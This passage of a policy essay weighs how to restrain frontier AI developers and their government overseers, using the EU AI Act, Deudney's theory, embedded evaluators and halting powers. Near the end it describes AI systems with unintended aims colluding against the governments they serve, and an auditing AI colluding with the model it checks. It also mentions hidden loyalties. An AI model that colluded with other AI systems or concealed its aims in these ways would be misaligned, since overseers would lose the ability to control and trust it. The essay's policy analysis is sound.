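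Later that month Clayton also became acting national cyber director, and he will serve until the Senate confirms a permanent one, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. One presidential appointee now runs intelligence, AI policy and cybersecurity policy. He can coordinate them easily, but nobody in that arrangement is independent of the president. Congress is the most likely outside check. Its new Democratic majorities will probably investigate the companies, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

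### Powers that bind

The European Union already has the kind of authority the accord lacks. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from such a company, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

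For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 0.1% of what Anthropic was worth when its shares began trading. Losing the European market would hurt more, but the Commission can't halt a training run in California. The act's preamble exempts some models that a developer uses only internally, but states that the most capable models should always be subject to the relevant duties. Those duties would be much harder to enforce on a model that nobody outside the company had seen than on one already on sale, because the Commission would depend largely on the company to report it.

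The act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed adds deadlines. For example, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Such a deadline would have shortened Australia's wait by a few days or weeks, but it would never have started for the American websites.

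Some American states have also passed binding laws. Illinois's SB 315 turned outside audits of frontier developers from a promise into a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. But California counts a loss of control over a model as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so an intrusion into a health portal that hurt nobody would probably not qualify, even though governments need to hear about near misses like this to get a warning.

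### Deudney's two dangers

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney made a general argument for restraining both sides. He called it republican security theory and based it on republican writers from ancient Greece to the nuclear age. It holds that people suffer violence both under anarchy, where nothing stops rivals from attacking one another, and under hierarchy, where a ruler whom nobody can stop turns on his subjects. Fixing either problem easily causes the other, since a ruler strong enough to end the fighting has nobody left to fear. Deudney's answer is an order in which several powers restrain one another, for which he coined the word "negarchy".

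His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept their militias. The federal government had only a small army, and its authority was divided among Congress, the president and the courts. This arrangement held for more than seventy years and then broke down over slavery.

Deudney argues that the amount of restraint people need depends on how badly they can hurt one another, which changes with technology and distance. Mountains and seas once let neighbours with no common law live in tolerable safety. Nuclear missiles ended that safety, and Deudney concluded that the nuclear powers should restrain one another through arms control, because both continued anarchy and a world state would be too dangerous.

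Deudney's book is about city-states, federations and nuclear powers, so applying it to AI companies extends his theory. A developer with decisive capability would resemble the lawless rival, and a president in sole command of a merged AI project would resemble the unchecked ruler. Following the timing argument would mean risking the second to prevent the first. On Deudney's reasoning, any rule that binds a developer should come with one that binds whoever enforces it, and both should be in place before AI makes the possible harm extreme. Forethought reaches much the same conclusion without his theory when it advises keeping several competing developers.

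The comparison is loose in one important respect, because Deudney's American states had militias, while a company has no army and is already subject to the government's laws. A company relies on the courts, its customers and the government's need for its work to protect it from officials. Those protections held fairly well in the Pentagon dispute.

The accord falls short of Deudney's standard because nobody outside a company can enforce it, and because it doesn't limit what officials may demand from the company.

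### Four ways to bind a developer and its overseers

Several concrete proposals would come closer. Ajeya Cotra, whose scenario of a company overpowering its state appeared earlier, wants developers to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. In September 2026 Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Congress could also pass a law letting an official halt a training run or a release.

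| Proposal | Who checks whom | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Sell any model used internally | Customers and rivals test the developer's best model, and an outside verifier checks that it is the best | The verifier finds a model in the company's logs that is not on sale |
| Train models to obey the law | A verifier checks the training, and the model refuses illegal orders from anyone | Tests reveal a hidden loyalty, or records show an unauthorised change |
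| Evaluators inside the labs | Outside experts watch the developer | They see it, or the company shuts them out |
| Power to halt training or release | An official checks the developer, and a court checks the official | Power use, chip records or inspectors show that a run has continued |

**Selling internal models** would directly reduce a developer's hidden lead. On the earlier assumptions, if AI made research ten times faster, a developer three months ahead would lead by a factor of about 180. If the law made it sell each model within a month of first using it, outsiders with the money could buy a model at most a month behind the company's own, cutting the lead to a factor of about 5.7. If research only doubled in speed, that one-month lead would be a factor of about 1.4. A government could use the purchased model to search its networks, and it would at least know what the company was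 capable of.

The rule would also fix a weakness in the order that took Fable 5 offline, which stopped sales but let Anthropic keep using the model internally. If a company may use only the models it sells, banning the sale of a model also stops the company from using it for research. Officials could then control internal use without any new power to direct research.

But the law would have to be worded carefully. A company could technically comply by charging a prohibitive price, or by selling a few copies while running a million of its own, so the law would have to cover price and quantity. It would also have to define when one of the many versions produced during research counts as a "model". The most serious problem is that some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone. Anthropic sold Mythos 5 only to a small group of defenders, and a rule requiring public sale would have forced it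 to either make the model available to criminals or give it up. Congress could instead allow sale to a limited list of buyers, such as government testers, rival developers and companies that protect important software. That would keep most of the benefit for the state's enforcement power, though someone would have to decide who belonged on the list.

Cotra also sees a difficulty in keeping several companies at the same level, because a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. Her own rule may tighten the race, since a rival that buys the leader's best model can study it and use it to catch up.

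**Law-obeying models** address another route to power, in which the army comes to depend on AI that secretly serves a firm's chief executive. If the AI refuses illegal orders, the chief executive cannot use it against the government, and officials cannot use it against the courts. This is the only one of the four proposals that directly restrains a president. In the earlier example of three independent checks, such a model could partly replace the soldiers and civil servants who might have refused illegal orders.

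Making models loyal to the law would take little extra work, because developers already train their models to follow written principles, but it would be hard to verify. Cotra wants internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train in a different loyalty, presumably through rules such as requiring several people to approve a change. An auditor can check those controls more easily than the model itself. Loyalty to the law is also an imperfect safeguard, because officials interpret the law themselves in secret programmes and may disagree about it in a crisis. If a model stopped work whenever two authorities disagreed, it would at least not help either of them win by force.

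**Evaluators inside the labs** would have the best chance of noticing things early. In eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR found, among other things, that research was moving faster than the company's public report suggested. OpenAI now has what Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

Suppose, with invented figures, that an on-site evaluator has a 20% chance each week of spotting a serious breach. The chance of spotting it is then about 59% within four weeks and about 93% within twelve. An auditor who visits once a quarter may arrive after everything has happened. On-site evaluators also make secrecy more conspicuous. A company can leave a model unmentioned without anyone noticing, but expelling a team of outsiders would be noticed and would itself warn the government.

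If evaluators report only to the board, as the accord's auditors do, the government learns no more than it did before. If they must report everything to the government, a company will fear for its secrets and keep the evaluators away from its most important work. A reasonable compromise would be to require evaluators to tell the government at once about a short list of facts. The list could include an undisclosed model stronger than any on sale, an intrusion into somebody else's system, a sharp jump in the speed of research, and a refusal to give evaluators access. To protect the company, the rules should also bar officials from using the reports for anything except safety and security.

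**A power to halt** is the only proposal that provides a means of enforcement. Amodei has asked for a power to block releases that fail safety tests, but people who accept the timing argument worry about a model that its developer never releases. A useful law would therefore cover training and internal use. It would have to cover experiments as well as large final training runs, because experiments use most of a lab's research computing.

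Congress could write a halting power that binds the government too. The law could let an official stop a training run but not order a company to train, change or hand over a model. It could make every halt lapse after thirty days unless a court renewed it, and apply to the government's own AI projects on the same terms. A president could still abuse the power by halting only the developers he disliked, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests, so a court would have to check for that. Congress might try to give the power to an official the president couldn't dismiss, but that protection may not hold, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals.

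### Is it cheaper than taking control?

The earlier formula allows a rough comparison of these measures with subordination. The invented figures are the same: a 10% chance that the firm needs control, a loss of 100 if it escapes, and a 95% chance that control succeeds if the state acts now. Suppose that a package of sale rules, evaluators and a halting power costs M and raises the chance that late control succeeds from 50% to 80%.

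Waiting with the package then has an expected loss of M + 0.1C + 2, where C is again the harm done by taking control. The expected loss is 0.1C + 5 for waiting without the package and C + 0.5 for taking control now. The package is the best choice if M is below both 3 and 0.9C − 1.5. If C is 5, both limits are 3. If C is 10, M still has to be below 3, because above that waiting without the package would be better.

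Subordination is the better choice if it does very little harm. If C is below about 1.7, subordination beats even a package that does no harm, because it succeeds more often. So advocates of early control have a coherent position if they believe the state will hardly ever abuse its power, slow useful research or start a race. Most of the evidence from 2026 makes that hard to believe. But the 80% figure is a guess, and much of the disagreement is about that number.

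### How the restraints could fail

The auditors may end up serving the companies they check, because the accord appears to let each company choose its own auditor, and the company would presumably pay it too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit although actual emissions were typically higher. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

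Congress could copy most of that by charging developers a fee and letting a public body assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Two inspectors can measure smoke from the same chimney and compare results, but auditors have no agreed way to measure whether a model might deceive its owner, and the accord doesn't provide one.

The companies may also write the standards. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have met since July to set up a self-regulatory body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Görgen. They plan to launch it by early 2027 and have it define how labs report incidents. Although the companies know more about these systems than anyone in government, a company that left a break-in at a foreign health service off its own list of incidents is a poor choice to decide which incidents should be listed.

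Another weakness of voluntary rules is that each company can recognise the danger and still refuse to slow down, because it expects its competitors to carry on. The policy researchers Sharma and Monalisa describe this problem in an essay on Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. A law that binds every American developer would stop companies from using domestic competition as an excuse, but they could still cite competition from China.

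Mutual restraint also needs rough equality of power. Today the government is far stronger than any developer, so the companies need protection more. That may reverse if one developer pulls far ahead. Rules that both sides accept now could protect each of them in turn, but only if they give someone else a means of control that a stronger company couldn't take back. By then, a stop switch at a data centre owned by another company would protect the state considerably better than a promise to admit evaluators, which would do little.

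Several proposals rely on one developer's AI to examine another's. This check could fail even if the systems are equally capable. Cotra points out that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the same training flaw could appear in all of them. In a scenario she cites, the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries both have aims their makers did not intend, and they cooperate against the two governments. If AI systems serving hostile militaries could cooperate, so could an auditor's AI and the model it audits. Human evaluators, simple tests and physical switches would still be useful, though slower.

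A fast takeoff, lasting three months for example, could be over before any of these measures took effect. The companies gave themselves about four months, from the end of September to the end of January, to agree on minimum internal standards. Clayton's recommendations will arrive two weeks after that, and a law would take much longer. Only measures already in operation when the takeoff began would help, which is a good argument for legislating early, as Congress did on atomic energy, but not for early state ownership.

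Congress could reduce the disadvantage by making a pause the default. Under a normal halting power, training continues until an official stops it, so every week of confusion helps the company. The law could instead require training to pause once research passes a measured speed, and to resume only when the evaluators clear it, so that confusion would hold the company back. This rule would put enormous pressure on the evaluators, whose deliberations would cost their hosts millions of dollars a day, and on the president to overrule them if China seemed close behind.
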